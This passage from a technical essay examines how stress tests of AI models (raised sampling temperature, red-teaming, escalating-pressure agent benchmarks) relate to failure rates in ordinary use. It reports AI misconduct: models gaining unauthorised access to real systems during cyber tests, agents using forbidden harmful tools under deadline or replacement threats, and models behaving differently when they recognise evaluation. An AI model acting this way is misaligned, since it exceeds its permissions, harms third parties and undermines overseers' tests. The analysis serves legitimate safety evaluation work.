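With such a law, testers could measure failures on long tasks, where failures are common, and calculate the rate on short ones. The formula gives a failure rate of 1.2% for a one-minute task. But Ord wrote in 2026 that the chance of failure per minute probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to such data and found shape parameters between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With a shape of 0.6 and the same half-life, the one-minute failure rate would be 5.8%, nearly five times as high.

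Zhao shows that these curves are not enough to determine how the failure rate changes within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a failure rate that falls over time, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Zhao looked instead at how often repeated runs agreed. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling rate, given several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Researchers therefore don't yet know whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task.

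### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Testers can't inspect a model for physical damage such as corroded contacts, so they need another way to decide whether two failures have the same cause. Suppose a customer asks an AI travel agent for a flight on 04/03, meaning 4 March, and the agent books one for 3 April.

The loosest definition is based only on the kind of input that triggers a failure, in this case an ambiguous date. It is easy to apply because the tester has the request, but an ambiguous date can lead to a wrong booking in more than one way. The model may read the date in the American order, or read it correctly and then pick the wrong line from a list of flights.

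A stricter definition also requires the same error in the reasoning. To check this, the tester reads the model's written reasoning and the record of its tool calls. Pan and colleagues caution that a model may produce a fluent explanation after reaching its answer, so the written steps may not be the ones that led to it. The tool calls are better evidence because they show which date the agent searched for.

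Under the strictest definition, two failures share a mechanism only if the same internal features produce both. Features are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something such as the American date order. If researchers suppress one pattern and the error disappears both under stress and in ordinary use, they have good evidence of a common mechanism. This is the closest equivalent to opening up a torch, but it requires access to the weights and a lot of work on each type of failure.

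Most testers can treat the failure mechanism as unchanged if the same kind of input leads to the same error in the reasoning. Testers who can examine the model's internal features should also check that those match.

The mix of failures can change even when the failure rate doesn't. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and separated consistent errors, where the model always picks the same wrong option, from inconsistent ones, where its choice varies. The inconsistent share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer. The researchers also split the answers to each question by whether the reasoning was longer or shorter than usual. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially more inconsistent, which a tester tracking only accuracy would have missed. This suggests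 a change in the mechanism of failure but doesn't prove one, because consistency describes the pattern of errors and not their cause.

### Applying the engineers' checks

Hong and colleagues write a system's failure rate as a sum over types of disruptive event, where each term is the rate at which that type of event arrives multiplied by the chance that one such event causes a failure. The sum has the same structure as the two reactions in the face cream, so it can also have a crossover.

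The following table uses invented figures for a travel-booking agent. The tester makes the requests longer and more cluttered at each level and counts failures per 100,000 requests.

| Type of failure (invented data) | Ordinary use | Mild stress | Medium stress | Severe stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a date | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Forgets one of the customer's conditions | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
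| Relies on an outdated price | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 31 | 60 | 190 | 1,170 |

The main cause of failure changes from misread dates in ordinary use to forgotten conditions at medium stress and above. Suppose a tester has only the total failure rates for medium and severe stress, which differ by a factor of 6.2, and assumes the rate falls by the same factor with each step down in stress. The tester would then forecast 5 failures per 100,000 in ordinary use, a sixth of the true figure.

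Engineers would look for a bend in the line, but a bend is a warning only if some law predicts a straight line. The total rises by factors of 1.9, 3.2 and 6.2 from one level to the next, which looks like a bend. However, "mild", "medium" and "severe" are only labels, and a tester could make the bend disappear by spacing them differently on the plot.

The tester can estimate each prompt's elicitation probability at two stress levels, which is more useful than comparing the spread of failure times. If stress only makes existing failures more frequent, the prompts that fail most often at the mild level should also be among those that fail most often at the severe level. A completely different set of failing prompts at the severe level would suggest a new failure mechanism.

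Sorting the failures by type works best here. At each step, misread dates double, forgotten conditions increase tenfold and outdated prices stay constant, so forecasting each type separately from the two harshest levels gives the correct total of 31. Real failures are unlikely to follow such regular factors. The severe test can also hide a type of failure, as heat did with the lamps. Outdated prices cause about a third of the failures in ordinary use, but someone who reads 20 failures from the severe test has an 84% chance of seeing none of this type.

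Testing under ordinary conditions is much easier for a model than for a cream. If the tester runs 20,000 ordinary requests, the forecast of 5 per 100,000 predicts one failure, but about six will occur. Six failures are enough to reject the forecast, and the test may take hours instead of months. The requests have to resemble real traffic, which is one reason developers replay real conversations. For a failure that occurs once in a million requests, the same check would require millions of ordinary requests and a grader that almost never raises a false alarm.

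## Raising the sampling temperature to reveal rare failures

Sampling temperature is a language model's closest equivalent to the oven temperature in an accelerated stress test. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely, so a tester might hope that a failure that normally appears once in a million answers will appear once in a thousand. The analogy with heat is mathematically exact for a single token but does not hold for a whole answer.

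### The softmax formula and the Boltzmann distribution

At each step, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z<sub>v</sub>. The sampling software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, where T is the sampling temperature:

P<sub>T</sub>(v) = exp(z<sub>v</sub> ÷ T) ÷ Σ<sub>w</sub> exp(z<sub>w</sub> ÷ T)

The sum runs over every token w, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities, and a higher T flattens them. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1, so a setting of 0 means greedy decoding, in which the software always picks that token.

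The Boltzmann distribution in physics has the same form. It gives the probability that a system at absolute temperature T is in a state i with energy E<sub>i</sub>:

P(i) = exp(−E<sub>i</sub> ÷ kT) ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(−E<sub>j</sub> ÷ kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant. A token's score corresponds to the negative of a state's energy, so an unlikely token is like a high-energy state. The exponential in the Arrhenius equation also comes from the Boltzmann distribution.

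Suppose a model can begin its reply to a hostile request only with a refusal or an offer to help, and at temperature T = 1 it offers to help once in 10,000 tries. Changing the temperature raises the odds to the power 1 ÷ T, so at T = 2 the odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 100, an acceleration factor of about 100. The logarithm of the odds is proportional to 1 ÷ T, so a tester who knew the rate at T = 2 could calculate the rate at T = 1 exactly. At T = 0.6, the model would offer to help only about once in 4.6 million tries.

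### Where the likeness ends

Raising the sampling temperature changes the chance that an answer fails, but it does not speed up decay, because nothing in a model decays. A cream kept at 45 °C for a week stays changed after it cools, whereas a model sampled at T = 2 for a week gives the same probabilities at T = 1 as it did before.

The other difference, which matters more for forecasting, is that the Boltzmann distribution applies to states of a whole system, whereas sampling software applies the softmax formula to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at every step. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", each half the time. After "Yes" it always continues in the same way, and after "No" it picks one of 100 equally likely continuations. If temperature acted on whole answers, raising it from 1 to 2 would cut the share of "Yes" answers from 50% to 9%, because each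 of the 100 rarer answers would become more likely relative to the common one. In real sampling the share stays at 50%, because "Yes" and "No" are equally likely as first tokens at any temperature.

A whole answer's probability at high temperature therefore depends on both its probability at T = 1 and the alternatives the model had at each step, so no single slope applies to all answers.

### A crossover between harmful and garbled answers

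The whole-answer version is still useful for showing what can go wrong. Suppose one harmful answer has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> at T = 1, and a million garbled answers have a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup> each. Almost all the remaining probability belongs to one safe answer. If each answer's weight is its probability to the power 1 ÷ T, the weights are

harmful: 10<sup>−4 ÷ T</sup>

garbled, all together: 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>−12 ÷ T</sup> = 10<sup>6 − 12 ÷ T</sup>

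The harmful answer is 100 times more likely than all the garbled ones together at T = 1, but 100 times less likely at T = 2. The two are equally likely when 8 ÷ T = 6, which gives T = 4/3. This is the same calculation as for the two reactions in the face cream, with the number of garbled answers in place of the pre-exponential factor A and their improbability in place of the activation energy.

| Sampling temperature | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Garbled answers together |
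|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 4/3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.05% | 99% |

The harmful answer is easiest to find a little below T = 2. At higher temperatures, the model produces more garbled text and fewer harmful answers, so a tester who kept raising the temperature might conclude that the model was getting safer.

Many systems also truncate, which means they discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. A common version, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With p at 0.95 and temperature applied first, the offer to help in the earlier example could not appear below T = 3.1, but just above that it would appear in one answer in 20. Failures above this threshold can't be used to estimate the rate in use, which is zero. La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits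 of Truncation Sampling* that some software truncates before it applies temperature, in which case the offer would not appear at any temperature.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, which sends a model the same prompt many times at several temperatures. The method borrows from a qualitative engineering test, but Broadwater uses it to estimate probabilities. This is legitimate as long as each estimate applies only to the temperature tested, because it then comes from counting failures and requires no extrapolation from one temperature to another.

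In a first phase, Broadwater sampled Gemma-3N-E4B, a small open model from Google, 100 times per prompt at each temperature. Failures included harmful answers and failures to refuse. The failure rate was about 5.5% at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. If the model runs at 0.7 in service, testing it at 1 gives an acceleration factor of 1.1, which would save about a tenth of the samples. Temperature also can't explain most of the failures at T = 1, since the rate at T = 0 was already nearly three-quarters as high.

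The second phase compared GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark organised by type of risk. Broadwater first took three answers per prompt at T = 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then took 100 at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure rates under repeated sampling that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilised only after 20 to 50 answers.

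If answers are independent, sampling three per prompt instead of 100 should make the average failure rate over all prompts noisier, but not systematically lower. Broadwater assumes independence, yet concludes that tests with few samples systematically underestimate how often models fail. Short tests do miss which prompts fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of getting through three tries without a failure, and a tester who saw no failures would wrongly classify it as safe.

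### Refusals that waver

Temperature affects consistency more clearly than it affects the rate of harmful answers. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the five answers to a prompt received differing labels for 7.8% of prompts at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1.

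Some of this inconsistency comes from the grader. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers at T = 0, yet the grader gave differing labels within 9 of these sets. Changes between refusal and partial help also account for some of it. When Larsen pooled all the temperatures, 24.9% of prompts had differing labels, but counting partial help as refusal lowered this to 11.4%.

Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the models may have produced less coherent text at that temperature, which a grader wouldn't count as compliance. This would fit the crossover in the table above. However, when La Rosa tested the same four models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, only Llama-3.1-8B had lost noticeable accuracy by T = 1, so incoherence is a doubtful explanation for the other three. Alternatively, some answers may have moved from full to partial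 help.

Answers varied most for requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm had so little agreement. A temperature sweep of this size mainly finds requests to which the model often gives conflicting answers. If a model helped with a plainly dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, the chance of seeing this in 20 answers would be about 0.2%.

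Other experiments also found effects that vary with the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models based on Llama gave more harmful answers on average at T = 0.7 than at T = 0, but models based on Mistral showed no discernible difference. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that received five safe answers out of five fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. That measure can fall even if the average answer is no worse. If half of all answers are safe, for example, the score is 50% when half the prompts always get safe answers and the rest never do, but about 3% when every answer has an independent 50% chance of being safe.

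### Refusals at T = 2

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at T = 1, 1.5 and 2. At T = 2, 91.9% of the answers to prompts the model had originally refused were still coherent refusals.

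For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers at T = 2 were harmful. Howard and colleagues take this as a sign of low risk. For a service with a billion queries a day, one harmful answer in 100 would be 10 million a day, but few services run at T = 2, and the rate at T = 1 can't be inferred from this figure alone. Grading errors could also explain much of the measured rate. The automatic graders' refusal labels matched the majority view of three human checkers on 45 of 50 answers. If the graders' harmfulness labels were wrong even 1% of the time, false alarms could account for most of the answers counted as harmful.

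Temperature also changed how the models refused. In Qwen2.5-7B, 72.5% of the answers to harmful prompts opened with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", at T = 1. At T = 2 only 47.3% did, mostly because the model refused in other words. A tester who counted every answer without a standard opening as a failure would see the failure rate nearly double, from 27.5% to 52.7%, even though the share of coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

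The researchers also examined this one model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features. One feature linked to refusal was active at 49% of the first four token positions at T = 1 and 41% at T = 2, while comparison features barely changed. Temperature affects only how each token is sampled, so the activity can differ only because the earlier tokens differ. For harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding, 57% of the answers at T = 2 began with the same four tokens as the greedy refusal, and the feature's activity matched too. Another 19% opened with a recognisable refusal in different words, and in these the feature was active less than half as often.

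These measurements show that refusals can change internally as well as in their wording. They don't settle whether failures at T = 2 have the same mechanism as failures at T = 1, because that would require comparing the failures themselves.

### Wrong answers and runaway text

The clearest evidence of a changed mechanism comes from questions with a checkable answer. La Rosa tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at T = 0.7, 1 and 1.3, without truncation. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy when T rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. Each test used only 50 questions, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the difference between the most and least affected models is large.

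In the six models that lost accuracy, the share of outputs that ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. The share of answers that were complete but wrong stayed flat or fell in all six.

Texts can hit the length limit for two different reasons. La Rosa had another model read a sample of the texts without knowing their temperature. Among the sampled texts from Llama-3.1-8B that hit the limit, every one at T = 0.7 was coherent reasoning cut short, while every one at T = 1.3 was degenerate text. A tester who only counted the texts that hit the limit would have concluded that the higher temperature made the same failure more frequent. On the mathematics questions, the grading program also hid the difference. When it found no proper answer, it used the last number in the text, so it recorded much of the gibberish as wrong answers.

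Longer answers give a model more chances to collapse. In La Rosa's tests at T = 0.7, answers were typically 212 tokens long in mathematics and 398 in multiple choice. If each token had a 0.3% chance of starting a collapse, 53% of answers of the shorter length would finish without collapsing, but only 30% of the longer ones. As La Rosa raised the temperature further with three models, each collapsed sooner on multiple choice than on mathematics, which fits this explanation.

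Raising the temperature may have no effect on ordinary errors. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three models short arithmetic problems at settings from greedy decoding to T = 1. Mixtral-8x7B answered 30.4% correctly with greedy decoding and 30.3% at T = 1. Qwen2.5-3B went from 11.7% to 12.1%, and all its failures were wrong numbers. The acceleration factor for these mistakes was close to 1. Only OLMoE-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got worse, from 5.8% to 3.8%.

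Retraining can also change how a model responds to temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Raising the temperature lowered Hermes's score on the multiple-choice questions by 19 points and Llama's by 38.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Anyone who runs an open model can choose the temperature, because they control the sampling software. Some closed models don't allow users to change it. According to LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 as having matching interfaces, so the earlier model presumably has the same restriction.

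OpenAI's models differ in which settings they support, particularly the newer reasoning models, according to the company's reference page *Create chat completion*. GPT-5 nano allows only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message that a user quotes in the company's forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. A later post, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.5 rejects a temperature setting by default, but that more reasoning models now accept one if the user turns reasoning off.

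Turning reasoning off to raise the temperature changes two conditions at once, and the model tested is no longer the one most people use. In separate experiments on open models, La Rosa and Howard and colleagues also turned reasoning off in the models that offered it, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models.

Testers also need to specify the temperature in normal use, because defaults vary. La Rosa found defaults of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a popular program for running open models), and 1 for the interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. A test at T = 1 is therefore a stress test only for systems with a lower default.

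### What a temperature sweep can tell a tester

Howard and colleagues' results can be used to check how well samples at higher temperatures predict those at lower ones. The table gives the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that received at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples. Some of these prompts were harmless, so not every such answer is a failure. The last column gives a forecast for T = 1, made by extending a straight line through only the two higher temperatures on an Arrhenius plot (the logarithm of the share against 1 ÷ T).

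| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Share at T = 2 ÷ share at T = 1 | Forecast for T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 4.9 | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 2.1 | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 1.9 | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 2.0 | 8.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 2.3 | 11.8% |
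| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 1.5 | 16.2% |

The sweep ranks the models fairly well. The two with the lowest shares at T = 1 also have the lowest at T = 2, though in the opposite order. The model with the highest share at T = 1 is third highest at T = 2, so the sweep could misrank two models with similar shares.

The results are worse as forecasts. All seven are too low, by between 6% and a factor of nearly 4. The face cream forecasts were also too low. A likely reason is that some prompts are borderline and occasionally get an answer at any temperature, while others get one only at high temperatures. The second group makes the line too steep.

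Borrowing an acceleration factor from another model doesn't solve the problem, because the factors range from 1.5 to 4.9. Applying Qwen2.5's factor to Llama's result at T = 2 would give 10.7% at T = 1, more than three times the true figure. Llama is a special case because the researchers replaced its default truncation method, under which 99.97% of its text at T = 2 was degenerate. Even without Llama, the factors range from 1.5 to 2.3. All of them describe shares of several per cent or more, so these data don't show how the factor behaves for a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

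A temperature sweep is more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur. A tester can collect coherent bad answers at a raised temperature, discard the garbled ones, and then run the same prompts thousands of times at the temperature used in service. If a failure appears there too, the tester can estimate its rate directly, without extrapolation. With access to the token probabilities, the tester can also calculate how likely each bad answer would have been at the service temperature, which is the starting point for importance sampling. Finding no bad answers at high temperature is weak evidence of safety, because garbled text may have crowded them out. The sweep also doesn't change the prompts, so it can't reveal failures that depend on requests missing from the test.

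## Red-teaming and high-pressure prompts as stress tests

To find failures caused by unusual requests, testers have to change the prompts. Some do this by red-teaming. Others give an agent an ordinary job and then put it under pressure by setting deadlines, making threats and blocking ways to finish it. Both methods produce failures quickly, but neither measures how often real users create the same situations.

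### Failure rates by kind of input

Suppose a company sorts all the queries its chatbot receives into kinds, such as recipe questions, coding problems and attempts at manipulation. The failure rate in use is then a sum over the kinds, much like Hong and colleagues' sum over disruptive events:

failure rate = q<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub>f<sub>3</sub> + …

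Here q<sub>i</sub> is the share of queries of kind i, and f<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a query of that kind causes a failure.

Red-teaming measures f for the kinds of input the team chose. It gives no information about q, because the team wrote the prompts. Its estimate of f is also usually too high for each kind of input as a whole. For example, a team that tries 500 manipulative prompts and reports the 20 that worked best has measured f only for those 20. Testers can correct for this selection if they know how likely each prompt was to be chosen, but a human team following its hunches rarely knows this.

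The missing shares can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, one query in 10,000 is hostile and the rest are ordinary.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hostile query | 40% | 5% |
| Failures per ordinary query | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hostile failures per million queries | 40 | 5 |
| Ordinary failures per million queries | 1 | 100 |
| Total per million queries | 41 | 105 |

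A red team would find model A eight times as easy to break, yet model B fails more than twice as often in use. The two models fail equally often when about one query in 3,500 is hostile. When the share of hostile queries is higher than that, model B is more reliable, so a company could not choose between the models from the red team's results alone. Comparing failure rates also leaves out how serious each failure is. If the failures on hostile queries were instructions for a weapon and those on ordinary queries were wrong train times, most companies would prefer model B at any realistic share of hostile queries.

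### What red-teaming does well

That difference in severity is a major reason for red-teaming. A severe failure may be too rare for anyone to see in ordinary samples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts from training, many kinds of test and the company's own red team. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, and no others as severe. Someone reading those transcripts at random would have needed to read about 120 million to expect one incident. All four came from cybersecurity tests that a single partner had built.

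Demanding tests can bring out such behaviour much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring hacking ability, not looking for misconduct, when it had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

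The rate of 9 in 43 applies only to the conditions of that test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Very few users give a model a hacking task under those conditions. Still, a developer can decide that such behaviour needs fixing without knowing how often it occurs in deployment, and ordinary sampling might not have revealed it before release.

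The case is stronger still when the model faces determined attackers, because hostile prompts are then the use condition. An attacker picks whichever kind of query works best instead of drawing one at random according to its share, so his chance of success depends on the largest f and hardly at all on the average. He can also keep trying, and a prompt that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

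A red team's success rate directly measures how often attacks succeed, so using it to forecast attackers' success requires no acceleration factor. It is a good forecast if the team has about the same skill, time and access as the attackers. The forecast can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the difference between harsh and mild conditions. It will be too low if attackers find new methods after the release, and too high if the company notices their repeated attempts and closes their accounts.

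### Raising the pressure step by step

Pressure tests come closer to an engineer's accelerated test, because the tester raises the stress in steps and records when the agent fails. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which an agent had a task and two simulated tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions named the harmful tool, warned against using it and described the consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent was told that the error was not its fault, so it could finish the task only by using the harmful tool.

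The agent then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. Each sequence had one of six themes, such as time, money or the threat of being replaced. In the time sequence, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour. The senders also rose in rank, from automated notices to senior executives and board members. The agent had up to 12 turns at each pressure level, and the run ended when it used the harmful tool or finished the last level without using it.

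Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used the harmful tool before any pressure message, and the share in which it had used it by the end of the last level. The final column is the average level at which failures occurred, counting the start as level 0.

| Model | No pressure | By level 12 | Ratio | Average level at failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
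| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 21 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
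| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. The relation between the two columns of rates is more useful.

### Could the final rates have predicted the first?

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost equally reliable without pressure, but at the last pressure level Gemini 2.0 Flash failed more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. It also failed more often than Qwen 3 8B, whose failure rate without pressure had been nearly sixteen times that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ranking reversal in the invented example therefore also happens with real models, although most of the others kept roughly the same rank.

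An acceleration factor averaged across models can give inaccurate forecasts for individual models. On average, the models failed in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% by the end, a factor of 2.5. Dividing Gemini 2.0 Flash's final failure rate by 2.5 gives a forecast of 31% without pressure, eight times the true figure. The same calculation for Qwen 3 8B gives 30%, about half the true figure.

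Extending each model's own curve back to zero pressure works for some models but not others. GPT-4o's failures accumulated fairly steadily, so a straight line through the later levels would give roughly the right starting rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly reached its final rate by level 4, so a line through only the levels after that would be almost flat and would predict a failure rate of nearly 79% without pressure, when the measured rate was 37.1%.

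The final rates also mix the effect of pressure with the effect of having more chances, since a model that got through all thirteen levels had thirteen opportunities to give in. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of failing at each level, whatever the messages contained, it would have failed in 46.5% of scenarios by the end, and the average level at failure would have been 5.3. It actually failed in 46.1% of scenarios, at an average level of 5.8. GPT-4o's overall result is therefore about what one would expect if stronger pressure had no more effect than asking again.

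This doesn't prove that the pressure had no effect. Scenarios differ, and the ones most likely to cause a failure drop out first, which should make later failures rarer unless something else raises the failure rate. More than 90% of GPT-4o's failures also came right after a new message. But GPT-4o gave up on the task at about half of the levels, and in this test giving up only brought the next message sooner. Repeating the mildest message twelve times would show how much of the increase came from persistence and how much from pressure. The case is clearer for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because thirteen chances of failure at 3.7% each would give a total of 39%, half of what Sehwag and colleagues measured.

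Even the rates without pressure don't describe ordinary use. In most real tasks the safe tool works, and there may be no harmful one available. Suppose the safe tool fails while a harmful substitute is available in one task out of 10,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash would cause about 4 failures per million tasks at its rate without pressure and 78 at its final rate. If the situation arose in one task out of 100, both numbers would be a hundred times larger. The test can't measure q, the share of tasks in which this situation arises.

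### Milder and more realistic pressure

Some newer tests stay closer to ordinary working conditions. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent contacts people on a company's behalf while a manager sends it messages. Depending on the condition, the manager applies no pressure, tells the agent once to broaden the outreach, expresses dissatisfaction three times with the number of people reached, or sends six messages that escalate over a working day. No message gives permission to break a rule or names a group of people the agent is not supposed to contact. If the agent asks for clarification, it gets one of five fixed replies, none of which grants permission. A real manager might well send such messages, so predicting an agent's behavior in deployment from this test requires less extrapolation.

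The design also tests why the agent breaks the rule. In one condition, the manager complains about content quality and doesn't mention audience size. If the agent contacts forbidden groups as often under this pressure as under demands for a larger audience, pressure in general causes the breaches. If it does so only when the manager wants a larger audience, the cause is the conflict between that demand and the rule. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a company whose managers care mostly about quality.

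*Agentic Pressure* (2026) builds the conflict into the task. For example, a traveller has to arrive urgently, but the rules forbid flying. The test measures rule-following separately from reaching the goal, and counts a justified refusal as a success when the task is impossible. This matters for forecasting because a deployed agent that explains why it can't finish a job will often be left alone, whereas an agent in PropensityBench got another message.

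Like Gupta's reworded requests, these tests have no scale comparable to temperature. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) sorts the sources of pressure into scarce resources, obstacles in the environment and social influence, and describes pressure as an accumulation of interacting constraints. Sehwag and colleagues made sure each level was harsher than the one before, but nobody has shown that moving a deadline an hour closer affects an agent as much as making the sender more senior. A tester therefore can't know how far "level 12" is from ordinary use.

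### Failures that only extreme prompts cause

High pressure can cause failures through a mechanism that is absent in ordinary use. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* points out that an agent with too little time left must either fail the task or skip a safety check. With enough time, it can complete the task and the check. The blocked tool in PropensityBench creates a similar choice. A failure rate measured under such pressure can't be scaled down to conditions where the agent doesn't face that choice, just as results from a cream tested above the melting point of its wax can't be scaled down to temperatures below it.

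The agents' explanations fit this account. Sehwag and colleagues had another model sort the reasons agents gave for using the harmful tool. The most common reason was that the task required it, but almost all the models sometimes cited the pressure, and this was a dominant reason for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B. An agent that has received no pressure message can't fail for that reason. However, Pan and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not describe what led to its answer.

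A harsh test can also be too lenient in some way the tester overlooked. The harmful tools in the main test had names that made the danger obvious. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the same tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's final rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 47.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.6%. So o4-mini seems to have relied heavily on the name to recognise what it shouldn't do. Software in real companies seldom has such obviously dangerous names. A test that used only the alarming names would therefore combine more pressure than usual with a clearer warning than usual, and its rate could be too high or too low as a forecast.

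Renaming the tools also gives testers who see only the agent's actions an easy way to distinguish two causes of failure. If a model uses a harmful tool under both names, it is probably overriding the rule. If it uses the tool only under the harmless name, it may not have connected the warning with the tool. Both failures look the same in the record of tool calls, but a developer would need different training to fix each one.

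### Behaving for the tester

The mechanism can also change because the model recognises the test. From an obviously artificial emergency, a model may infer that nothing real is at stake, or that someone is checking how it behaves. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats, which is a problem for pressure tests because most of them use agents.

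Recognising a test spoils the forecast only if the model then behaves differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research on whether models do. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about being tested in models' written thoughts, and the models covertly broke rules less often when they were more aware of the test. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the awareness themselves. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, but the same prompts might cause both the mention and the safer behaviour.

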